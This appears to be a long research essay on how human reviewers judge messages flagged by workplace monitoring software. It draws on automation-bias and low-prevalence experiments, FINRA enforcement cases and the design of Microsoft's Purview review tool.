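The calculations for the invented brokerage assumed a reviewer who clears 98% of false flags. No published study seems to have measured this rate for workplace messages. To measure it, researchers would need messages that someone had already judged independently, and would have to compare reviewers who saw a flag with reviewers who saw the same message without one. Firms hold the messages, and they have little reason to publish how often their staff judge them wrongly.

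### What is known about workplace messages

In *Detecting Employee Misconduct and Malfeasance*, Valkanas, Ipeirotis and colleagues (2018) describe a monitoring system they built for a large international bank and some smaller firms. Confidentiality and legal requirements kept them from reporting results on real data or the number of cases, so they used data made to resemble the real data. They checked whether the system ranked flags that reviewers had escalated above flags that reviewers had closed. This test treats every reviewer's decision as correct, so it can't show when a reviewer wrongly upheld a flag. The system can also count past escalations against an employee or their close colleagues as evidence. One wrongly upheld flag could therefore make the sender, and perhaps their close colleagues, look more suspicious next time.

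A-Team Insight relays a figure of over 90% false flags, which presumably reflects how many flags reviewers clear. If so, reviewers do not simply accept whatever a lexicon flags. But the figure leaves out any false flags that reviewers upheld, because the firm counts those as true.

In *Say 'YES' to Positivity*, the closest study of real email, Bhat, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) had 76 paid annotators judge sentences from the mailboxes of an anonymised technology company. In the first round, software picked out sentences that looked hostile or demeaning. The annotators rejected more than 97% of them, finding only 2.74% toxic, even though one vote out of three was enough to label a sentence toxic. In a random batch of about 800 sentences, the toxic share was 0.29%, which is only two or three sentences. The study did not test whether knowing that software had picked a sentence would have changed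 the annotators' judgments.

Their figures on agreement matter more for reviewers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a sentence was offensive, which covered threats, harassment and profanity, but only 0.29 on impoliteness and 0.32 on malicious gossip. About seven in ten of the toxic sentences were impolite, and fewer than one in ten were offensive. So for much of what a policy on respectful behaviour would flag, people do not agree on which flags are false. Dana's promise to cover a customer's losses is easier to judge because the rule is specific.

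### Checking a machine's suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure, and decided whether the figure was right. Participants were told that an AI had taken the figures from the tables, but the researchers had written them. The first three figures were all right or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. Only the other seven, four of which were wrong, counted towards the results.

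Participants caught 82% of the errors when the figure contained a mistake such as a wrong digit, and about 77% when it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when the figure broke one of the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. A reviewer can judge a flag on a standard email footer at a glance, much like a wrong digit. A flag on a harsh remark is more like the broken definition, because the reviewer has to decide whether the remark meets the company's definition of harassment.

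The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the uncaught errors came from trust in the AI. Participants may instead have found the definitions hard. One table supports this reading. The suggested figure was correct, but recognising that took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants accepted it, though anyone deferring to the AI would have done so.

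Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism helped overall in a task where most of the figures were wrong. It would help even more in a queue of messages flagged by a lexicon, where nearly every flag is false, though sceptical reviewers would also dismiss some real problems.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Half the participants had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer than the others, though Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak. This gives some support to the worry that forms requiring a reason only for clearing a flag may discourage reviewers from clearing flags.

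Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task closer to message review, because participants had to interpret what people meant. They asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In the main set of excerpts, majorities working without help chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had suggested. Majorities who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, and telling participants that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

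If the unaided majorities were right, 60% of the suggestions were wrong and people accepted at least two-thirds of those. This probably overstates the errors, because the unaided workers often disagreed with each other, and a suggestion may have reminded people of a suitable label they had overlooked among the twenty available. The people who saw suggestions weren't obviously careless. They spent no less time on each excerpt than the unaided workers and failed the comprehension questions about as often. They were also more confident in their answers.

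Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's score for agreement with people rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. An employer who estimates a classifier's precision from the decisions of reviewers who have seen its flags may similarly overestimate it.

### Professionals judging applicants and images

For the European Commission research centre's study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a sum of money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

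One group of 460 decided alone. A second group saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs to the same extent, and neither very closely. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The discriminatory AI still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, but those who saw its grades favoured men, and Italian applicants lost out too. The experiment did not measure the share of errors caught because it did not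 define a right answer for each pair.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the experiment supports this. But the summary could mislead by saying that overseers are just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one without mentioning how little they followed either. A reviewer can reject most of a system's advice and still make decisions that lean in the same direction as that advice.

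Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment followed AI recommendations much more closely than those in the Commission's experiment. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias. The results may differ because the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, whereas applicants in the Commission's experiment differed in education, income and interview scores. With equal candidates, participants had no particular reason to overrule any single recommendation, and a reviewer judging a borderline message is in much the same position.

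Only one of these experiments, from medicine, had specialists do a routine part of their own work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the staff repeated the task with estimates from a working AI, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

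The AI also introduced new mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected an error 29 times and created one 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560), in line with the 6% to 11% found in other medical fields.

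That percentage understates how often experts gave way to wrong advice, because they could do so only when the AI was wrong and they had been right, and most of the 560 judgements were not such cases. If there were 150 of these, for example, pathologists gave way in about a quarter of them. But some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made two weeks apart.

Half the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure raised the average error of the overturned judgements from 19 points to 28, but did not make them more frequent. It also made participants rely more on the AI overall. The countdown may not reproduce the pressure on a message reviewer working towards an hourly target.

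The table compares the four main experiments. The pathology averages are for estimates without the countdown.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the machine was wrong | With its output | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | 4 of the 7 figures that counted | Caught 82%, 77% or 31% of errors, depending on type | Not tested |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 online participants | No agreed right answer | Majorities chose 81–87% of GPT-4's labels | Majorities chose 40% of them |
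| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 personnel and banking professionals | One of two AIs discriminated throughout | Chose the AI's clear favourite about 55% of the time | Favoured women and Germans |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | Substantial errors on about half the images | Average error 11.7 points; 7% of judgements went from right to wrong | Average error 13.6 points |

### Do experts resist better?

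A possible explanation for these results, which would reassure compliance departments, is that experts doing their own work resist wrong output better than online workers paid by the task. The online workers who labelled conversations took most of GPT-4's suggestions, while the personnel and banking professionals largely kept to their own judgement. Among the pathology staff, those with more experience relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it, reliance fell by 0.06 from each of the four experience bands to the next. That is a modest difference, and only two of the 28 staff had less than five years' experience.

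Other evidence fits the explanation poorly. The online participants in the emissions experiment caught about four in five of the simple errors. The personnel and banking professionals were not really doing their own jobs either, since hiring does not normally involve predicting who will add numbers fastest. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of people who worked with AI advice. The studies' findings conflict on whether experts in a field show automation bias, even where the AI systems played a similar role, and too few of the studies tested the system's intended users. None of the four experiments in the table gave experts and online participants the same task.

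How easily people can check the output explains as much as their expertise does, since the same participants caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. Expertise probably helps mostly by making more things easy to check. A supervisor who has worked on a trading desk can see at once that a suspicious phrase is ordinary slang, but a reviewer at an outside contractor can't. Compliance training doesn't help a reviewer tell whether two colleagues were joking, though, so experts may be no better than online workers at judging those flags.

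### People, machines and both together

Whether adding a reviewer improves the result depends on whether the reviewer or the AI judges better alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

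The Commission's experiment is an example of this loss. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, yet those who saw an AI's grades earned no more than those who decided alone. The comparison somewhat favors the AIs, because they had learned from the same pool of applicants they then graded.

Human review improves on a lexicon because reading a whole email is almost always a more accurate way to judge it than matching it against a list of words. Without review, the invented brokerage would accuse thousands of innocent people every month. A language model that reads the email in context may recognise improper promises better than a tired reviewer, in which case the reviewer's changes will on average make the result worse. A firm may still need the reviewer, for instance to comply with the GDPR, but it should not assume that every override is a correction.

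Reviewers' standards can also shift with the rest of the queue. In a laboratory study, Roegiest and Cormack (2016, *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*) found that people judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when the rest of the set was random or of uncertain relevance, but only 42% of the time when software had选 chosen documents that were probably relevant. If this carries over to messages, a borderline remark looks worse among email footers than among real threats. A lexicon that flags many harmless messages would then lead reviewers to uphold more false flags on borderline ones, although distrust of the flags could have the opposite effect.

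### Dialect and manner of writing

False flags affect some people more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used sets of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The annotators who labelled the training tweets had marked this dialect as toxic more often, and the classifiers learned to do the same.

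Models can also mistake swearing for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that a model scored as most hateful and found that, on average across languages, 38% were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services both over-flag and under-flag messages when the wording varies.

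These tools were made for social media, and at work they can both miss toxic messages and flag harmless ones. Bhat and colleagues ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, on the technology company's email, and it flagged only about 0.1% of the email. It gave a low score of 0.15 to a piece of gossip that annotators considered toxic. An employee who swears cheerfully at a friend is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who belittles a colleague in polite language.

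Fair review alone would not undo such a bias. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 200 harmless messages from one group of employees and 100 from another group of the same size. A reviewer who wrongly upholds 2% of false flags from either group leaves four wrongful findings in the first and two in the second. The total is much smaller, but the first group still has twice as many. To even this out, the reviewer would need half the error rate for the group whose way of writing the software handles worse, and reviewers may find that same writing harder to judge.

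Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers of flagged workplace messages reject false flags, but the evidence on moderators is not encouraging. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites field studies in which moderators struggled to stay neutral when policies were vague or work pressure was high, and treated users more strictly if they wrote directly or in the vernacular. The professionals in the Commission's experiment tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Replacing names with pseudonyms, as Microsoft's software does by default, would hide some cues about the sender but not their dialect.

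Sap and colleagues also found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. A reviewer who knows the dialect, or at least knows that the classifier handles it badly, may therefore correct some of the bias. But employers in Europe could rarely justify giving reviewers a note on the sender's probable dialect, because it would reveal something about the sender's ethnic background. Choosing reviewers who are familiar with how staff write to each other avoids that problem.

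### Does requiring a reviewer make bad software acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies can also do harm, because they reassure people and so make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software. They also shift the blame for the software's errors from the agencies and vendors that chose and built it to the staff who use it.

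Parts of the argument fit message monitoring well. The criticism clearly applies to California's rules, under which an employer need not give notice or hear appeals if its reviewer meets the state's test. The point about blame fits too. If a reviewer with 400 flags to read in a day upholds a false one, the firm can call it human error, although the firm chose the lexicon and set the workload. The criticism applies less to the EU AI Act, at least in the Commission's draft reading, because having a person check the output does not take a system off the high-risk list.

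One reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness partly through the correction of biased output, but it also treats accountability and empathy as aspects of fairness. On this view, an employee accused over a message benefits from facing a person who can listen and change the outcome, even if that person seldom finds a mistake. This is a good argument for a hearing before any discipline. It is a weaker argument for having a reviewer work through the queue, because that reviewer normally never speaks to the sender and may not even know the sender's name.

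Another reply is that Green's view of what people can do is too general. The experiments range from participants who caught four in five errors to groups who accepted most of what a model suggested, and the pathologists were more accurate with a faulty AI than without it. For flags from a lexicon, a reviewer who reads the messages spares far more innocent people than any realistic change to the word list would. Rather than simply removing the reviewer, Green suggests that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

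The experts and officials who discussed the Commission's experiment wanted to keep people in the process but stop relying on individual overseers. They also wanted to monitor the outcomes of decisions, including overrides. The professionals themselves asked for guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Message reviewers rarely get such feedback, since a cleared message usually isn't looked at again and an upheld one goes to someone else.

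Green's demand for evidence in advance is therefore more convincing than the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Most employers have no equivalent of public approval, though the consent of a German works council comes close. But before the software goes live, any employer could give reviewers harmless messages, some with flags and some without, and count how many of each they judge to be violations. If they judge far more of the flagged messages to be violations, they are following the flag, and the firm should not tell staff or regulators that a person makes the decision.

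## Whether reviewers catch real problems

In April 2026 Great Point Capital, a Chicago brokerage with about 200 representatives, agreed to pay a $250,000 fine in a settlement with FINRA. Part of the case concerned one representative who sent retail customers more than a thousand emails with misleading, exaggerated or promissory statements about private placements, which are investments that companies sell outside the public markets. FINRA (2026) found that dozens of the emails also falsely presented the sender as an investment banker. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $250k fine on Great Point Capital for alleged rule violations* reports that the email failures occurred between May 2019 and February 2022.

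Great Point's software flagged 130 of the emails, and its supervisors marked all 130 as compliant, according to FindKnowDo's summary of the settlement, *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*. FINRA doesn't give that count in its own summary and writes that supervisors marked "all of the emails" as compliant, which a reader could take to mean all thousand. Great Point neither admitted nor denied the findings. It did nothing about the representative until a regulatory request prompted an internal investigation, and then it let the representative resign.

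### The software's misses and the supervisors' misses

The software flagged at most 13% of the misleading emails, missing at least 870, while the supervisors wrongly cleared 130. But the software flagged the same person almost once a week for nearly three years, and if the supervisors had upheld one of those flags, the firm would have had reason to read the rest of that mailbox. Even software with poor recall will usually flag someone who breaks a rule repeatedly. If each email independently has a 13% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 75% for ten emails, but only 13% for a single promise like Dana's.

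Random lapses are unlikely to explain the supervisors' record. Even a reviewer who upheld only 5% of correct flags, at random, would clear 130 correct flags in a row only about once in 800 attempts. The errors must therefore have had a common cause. The supervisors may not have read the emails, or they may have thought the wording was normal for private placements. They may also have cleared each new flag because they had cleared the last one from the same sender.

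The fine also covered the firm's surveillance of trades, so its size doesn't show how seriously FINRA took the emails. The written procedures for trade surveillance did not describe what staff should look for in an alert or when to escalate it, and nobody reviewed their decisions to close alerts. The firm did have escalation procedures for emails, according to FindKnowDo, but failed to enforce them.

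### Alerts that nobody really judged

J.P. Morgan Securities had a similar problem on a larger scale. In April 2026 it agreed to a $3.25 million fine after FINRA found that it had not acted reasonably on thousands of alerts about one representative's customers. Many of these customers had invested with borrowed money, and some lost heavily when markets fell in March 2020. The firm has since paid more than $55 million to customers who complained.

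In other cases, hardly anyone reviewed the messages. MCAP, a New York brokerage, let some senior staff review their own messages, and so failed to review thousands of messages properly over about seven years. It missed at least 27 emails in which a former principal misled companies about the status of their regulatory filings.

The largest numbers come from trade surveillance. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a firm whose system generated more than 15 million alerts, nearly all of which staff closed without meaningful review. Spending ten seconds on each would take more than 40,000 hours, and the firm had at times relied on a single employee. At Canaccord Genuity, which FINRA (2026) fined $20 million in March, more than three-quarters of the daily surveillance reports from October 2016 to May 2022 went unread for at least a year. The software logged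 whether anyone had reviewed the reports, but the responsible managers didn't check the log for over four years.

These cases came to light because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often reviewers at an ordinary firm miss problems. Experiments are a better guide, although none used real compliance reviewers.

### When problems are rare

People searching for something miss it far more often when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for target objects in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since found the same effect with letters, road hazards and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained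 radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. But it made people want much more evidence before reporting a target, shifting this criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported more extreme effects, a pattern that often arises when weak results go unpublished.

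Some of this reluctance is sensible for a reviewer. If only 1.2% of flags are right, as with the invented brokerage's lexicon, a doubtful email is probably harmless, and a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should clear it. The firm's interest is different, because wrongly clearing a promise to cover losses can cost far more than a needless second look. If the trouble is reluctance, telling reviewers to pass on doubtful messages should help more than telling them to concentrate, though it would also send more harmless messages to a second reader. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that raised detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, and it also raised false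 alarms.

Continuous feedback has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because people who are repeatedly told there was nothing to find come to expect nothing. Message reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse. David Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that as threatening faces became rarer in a series, people began to call milder faces threatening. In message review, the direction probably depends on the rule. A promise to cover losses is a fairly fixed category, and a reviewer who almost never sees one may well overlook it. Disrespect has no fixed boundary, so a reviewer who sees few real insults may start upholding flags on curt remarks. Roegiest and Cormack's readers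 fit this second pattern, since they were more willing to call a document relevant when they had fewer clearly relevant ones to compare it with.

### Rare attacks in an email inbox

The experiment closest to message review used email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants in a simulated clerical job 300 emails to handle, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks (3, 15 or 60 per person). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically, dropping by about the same amount each time attacks became half as common. The result at 1% is the least certain because each participant faced only three attacks.

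Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox": as security software stops more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people get worse at catching them. A better monitoring tool should have the opposite effect, because it removes harmless messages from the reviewer's queue and so makes real problems more common there. At the invented brokerage, each tool flagged 60 real problems, which made up 1.2% of the lexicon's flags and 12% of the classifier's. If the reviewer missed 30% of the real problems in the lexicon's queue and 20% in the classifier's, they would uphold 42 with the lexicon and 48 with the classifier. A firm that compares the tools only by hours saved overlooks this gain.

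The 30% figure is an illustration, because reviewers read emails rather than scan pictures. Few of the laboratory studies tested target rates below 1%, so they can't show what happens when only one in a thousand of a lexicon's flags is correct.

### Pace and tiredness

In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested how well people sustain attention in work that resembles network security. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched a scrolling table of internet addresses and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already on the screen. They caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last.

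Pace mattered more than time. Volunteers caught 89% of matches when the table moved eight times a minute and 66% when it moved sixteen times. The results table shows the combined effect of pace and rarity.

| Pace | Matches in 20% of updates | Matches in 5% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% caught | 89% caught |
| 16 updates a minute | 77% caught | 56% caught |

At the slow pace, rarity did no harm. Each cell had only six people, and the combined effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so another experiment would have to confirm it.

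Some of this applies poorly to messages. Volunteers had three seconds to respond before a match counted as missed, while an email stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) draws the same distinction between older attention experiments and the screening of medical images. A tired reviewer is more likely to read less of each email than to miss something that flashes past, so the drop after half an hour is weak evidence for how long a reviewer's shift should be. The result on pace is more useful. Reviewers may choose how long to spend on one message, but the number of flags and the number of staff determine the average time per message, as Sawyer and colleagues point out for security teams.

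Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute the misses to drifting attention. But a person whose attention drifts should become worse at telling targets from non-targets, and Caruso and colleagues found no such decline on average. A firm could address drifting attention with breaks and varied work, whereas reluctance to escalate calls for clearer instructions on when to do so.

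### Alert fatigue

Security analysts call it alert fatigue when constant false alarms lead people to stop taking alarms seriously. Much of the evidence comes from analysts' own accounts. For a 2022 study, Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed staff of security operations centres, who said that most alarms came from "benign triggers", meaning that the alarm had correctly detected the behaviour it was built to detect but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. Email footers are the equivalent in message monitoring, since a lexicon that flags "guarantee" correctly detects the word in a routine footer.

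One of the best-known examples is the theft of about 40 million customers' card details from the American retailer Target in late 2013. Security software had raised alarms about the intruders before the theft became known, but Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. As at Great Point, people dismissed a correct alert, though nobody can prove that earlier false alarms caused the decision.

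Better measurements come from medicine. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. They found no sign that responses to a newly introduced alert declined over time. If message reviewers behave similarly, repeated flags do more damage than time in the job, and a firm could reduce that damage by grouping identical matches so that a reviewer decides on them once.

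### How well lawyers find relevant documents

The largest body of evidence on people reading business documents comes from lawsuits, in which a company must find and hand over everything relevant. The older studies are discouraging. In 2010 Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two new teams re-read 5,000 documents that lawyers had already reviewed for the telephone company Verizon. The teams picked out only 49% and 54% of the documents that the original lawyers had marked as relevant. A year later Grossman and Cormack estimated that human reviewers in a 2009 research exercise had found 59% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 77% for teams that used classifiers.

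Reviewers often disagree about what counts as relevant. In a 2000 study, Ellen Voorhees compared three people's judgements of the same documents. In any pair, both people had marked only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant.

Simple agreement rates hide this when few items are relevant. Suppose two reviewers at the invented brokerage each uphold 80% of the correct flags and clear 98% of the false ones, and make their mistakes independently. They would agree on 96% of the lexicon's 5,000 flags. But of the roughly 253 messages that at least one of them upholds, both would uphold only about 40, or 16%. The 96% agreement rate mostly reflects how many flags are obviously false.

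Recent comparisons with language models suggest that many relevant documents are still lost during human review. In the opioid litigation that Cormack and Grossman re-analysed, reviewers rejected about a third of the relevant documents that either tool had found, far more than the tools had missed. The human teams that sorted research abstracts did about as well as the language model, but abstracts are short and explain what a study is about, which company emails seldom do.

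If message reviewers resembled the opioid reviewers, they would uphold about 40 of the lexicon's 60 correct flags instead of the 48 used in the earlier calculations. The comparison is rough, because lawyers judge whether a document relates to a broad subject and the answer key was one expert's opinion. Reviewers should make fewer mistakes with a narrow rule, like the one against covering customers' losses. A rule on respectful conduct probably wouldn't reduce mistakes, because Bhat and colleagues' annotators seldom agreed on what was impolite.

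### Messages that the software never flags

People who rely on an alarm tend to stop looking for themselves. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that occasionally failed to announce an event. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. In a 2004 study of mammograms by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, readers using software that marked suspicious spots caught fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than readers without the software.

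Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with message reviewers. The students could see every instrument, but a reviewer sees an unflagged message only if the firm sends one, so even a careful reviewer can't catch problems in the messages that are never sent for review. The experiments apply more directly inside a flagged message, where the highlighting serves as the aid and a reviewer who relies on it could miss the unhighlighted promise four lines above the footer.

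The danger for the firm is believing that its monitoring catches more problems than it does. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron studied lawyers who used word searches on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and estimated that the lawyers had found only about 20%. The search system is obsolete, but a lexicon works on the same principle.

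The brokerage Raymond James had such gaps. It relied mainly on a lexicon that did not suit its risks, such as representatives borrowing from customers, according to Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder*. It also failed to apply the whole lexicon to the emails of about 1,300 representatives whose branches ran their own servers. The review team was too small for the growing number of alerts, but a larger team would not have seen the emails that the lexicon missed.

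The obvious remedy is to read unflagged messages at random. Wilson-Davis was the brokerage that alternated weekly between random and flagged emails, according to BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth*. FINRA objected that the firm's written procedures did not describe the scope of the review, its frequency or who was responsible for it. One hundred emails every other week come to 2,600 a year, and at the invented brokerage's base rate, that sample would contain a real problem about once in four years. It would mainly show the compliance chief how brokers and customers write to each other, and so which phrases were missing from the list of 24 search terms.

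## Setting up the review of a flagged message

FINRA objected that Wilson-Davis's written procedures did not identify who was responsible for reviewing emails, and other brokerages have made the same mistake. According to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Landolt Securities for deficient supervision of electronic communications*, Landolt agreed to pay $25,000 because its procedures did not identify reviewers, set a review schedule, or give reasonable guidance on how to review emails or handle problems in them.

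A firm has to name the reviewers and decide what they see and when, how they record a decision, and what happens to the employee. Researchers have tested some of these choices, though almost never on workplace messages. Microsoft's public documentation for its monitoring product, Purview Communication Compliance, gives a detailed example of these choices in a real system.

### Who reviews

Most firms choose between compliance staff, line managers and outside contractors to review flagged messages. Compliance staff know the rules but may not understand a trading desk's slang. Line managers understand the slang, but a breach in their team reflects badly on them, and they may profit from sales won through a misleading email. Contractors have no tie to the message's author, but they don't know the people or the business and rarely have the authority to overrule anyone.

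No published experiment seems to have compared compliance staff, people from the business and contractors as reviewers. In Ziadeh and Knoche's survey, the four studies that found no automation bias all had experts doing tasks from their own field, and studies that did find it among such experts found much weaker evidence. Many of the other studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. This counts against using contractors paid per message, who have the same incentive. Compliance staff can sensibly make the decision and ask someone from the business what a phrase means, provided that person doesn't manage the message's author. At American brokerages, the arrangement also has to include the licensed supervisor, who remains responsible.

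Nobody should review their own messages. In April 2026 FINRA fined MCAP $125,000, partly for letting some of its principals (licensed supervisors) review their own. The firm had about 50 registered staff (FX News Group, *FINRA imposes $125k fine on MCAP*), so someone else could surely have reviewed those messages.

The MCAP case also shows that a name in a log is weak evidence of who acted. A former principal used a colleague's user ID and password for regulatory filings, which made the colleague appear responsible for more than 75 forms. A review log has the same weakness if staff share passwords.

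In Microsoft's product, each policy lists the people whose messages the software scans and the people who review them. Microsoft does not accept a group address as a reviewer, so every reviewer is an identifiable account. A firm could put its compliance team's own messages under a separate policy and assign a reviewer from the legal department. The product also lets a firm assign policy writing and message review to different staff, which makes it harder for a reviewer to remove a search term that keeps flagging a friend's messages.

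A warning sign is a reviewer who never upholds a flag on one person or team when other reviewers do.

### The conversation and the author's name

For a Teams chat, Microsoft shows up to five messages before and after the flagged one, and up to twenty each way if the reviewer asks for more. This fits the compromise between privacy and context, because the reviewer sees only a few messages at first and has to choose to see more. Emails do not have this view, so a reviewer who wants to know what the sender promised the same customer last month has to look for the earlier correspondence.

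Twenty messages are also too few to reveal months of bullying, so the software displays a notice when it detects repeated behaviour by one sender towards the same recipient within 30 days. The notice helps reviewers recognise harassment, where a single message may look trivial, but it can also lead them to see the sender as a repeat offender before they read the new message.

Microsoft's AI assistant can only summarise flagged messages of 100 to 15,000 words, and most chat messages are shorter than that. When it summarises a single Teams message, it leaves out the surrounding conversation. It therefore doesn't help with the short, ambiguous messages that depend most on context.

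Sometimes the reviewer can't see the match because the word is in a link address, an image description or the name of an attachment. Microsoft instructs reviewers to download the message and search the underlying file. A reviewer in a hurry will more likely conclude that the software made a mistake. If reviewers often clear messages without finding what triggered the flag, the firm should change the display.

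Microsoft's analysts, who do the first review, see a pseudonym instead of the message author's name by default. Microsoft says the pseudonyms are meant to prevent bias and conflicts of interest. Its investigators, who handle more serious cases, always see the name.

Pseudonyms can also hide a conflict of interest. A reviewer who sees only a code won't know to step aside when the author is a friend, so the firm has to exclude such pairings when it sets up the policy. Pseudonyms also hide the author's title and department, and a harsh sentence means something different from a manager than from a peer. The best first view would probably show the relationship, such as "manager to team member", without the names, although in a small team this may identify both people.

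### The reason for the flag

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers judge a message better when they know why the software flagged it, though firms often assume they do. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. Highlighting a credit card number meets this condition because the reviewer can check it at a glance, but highlighting "guarantee" in Dana's footer doesn't, because the reviewer still has to read the whole email to know whether the word is harmless.

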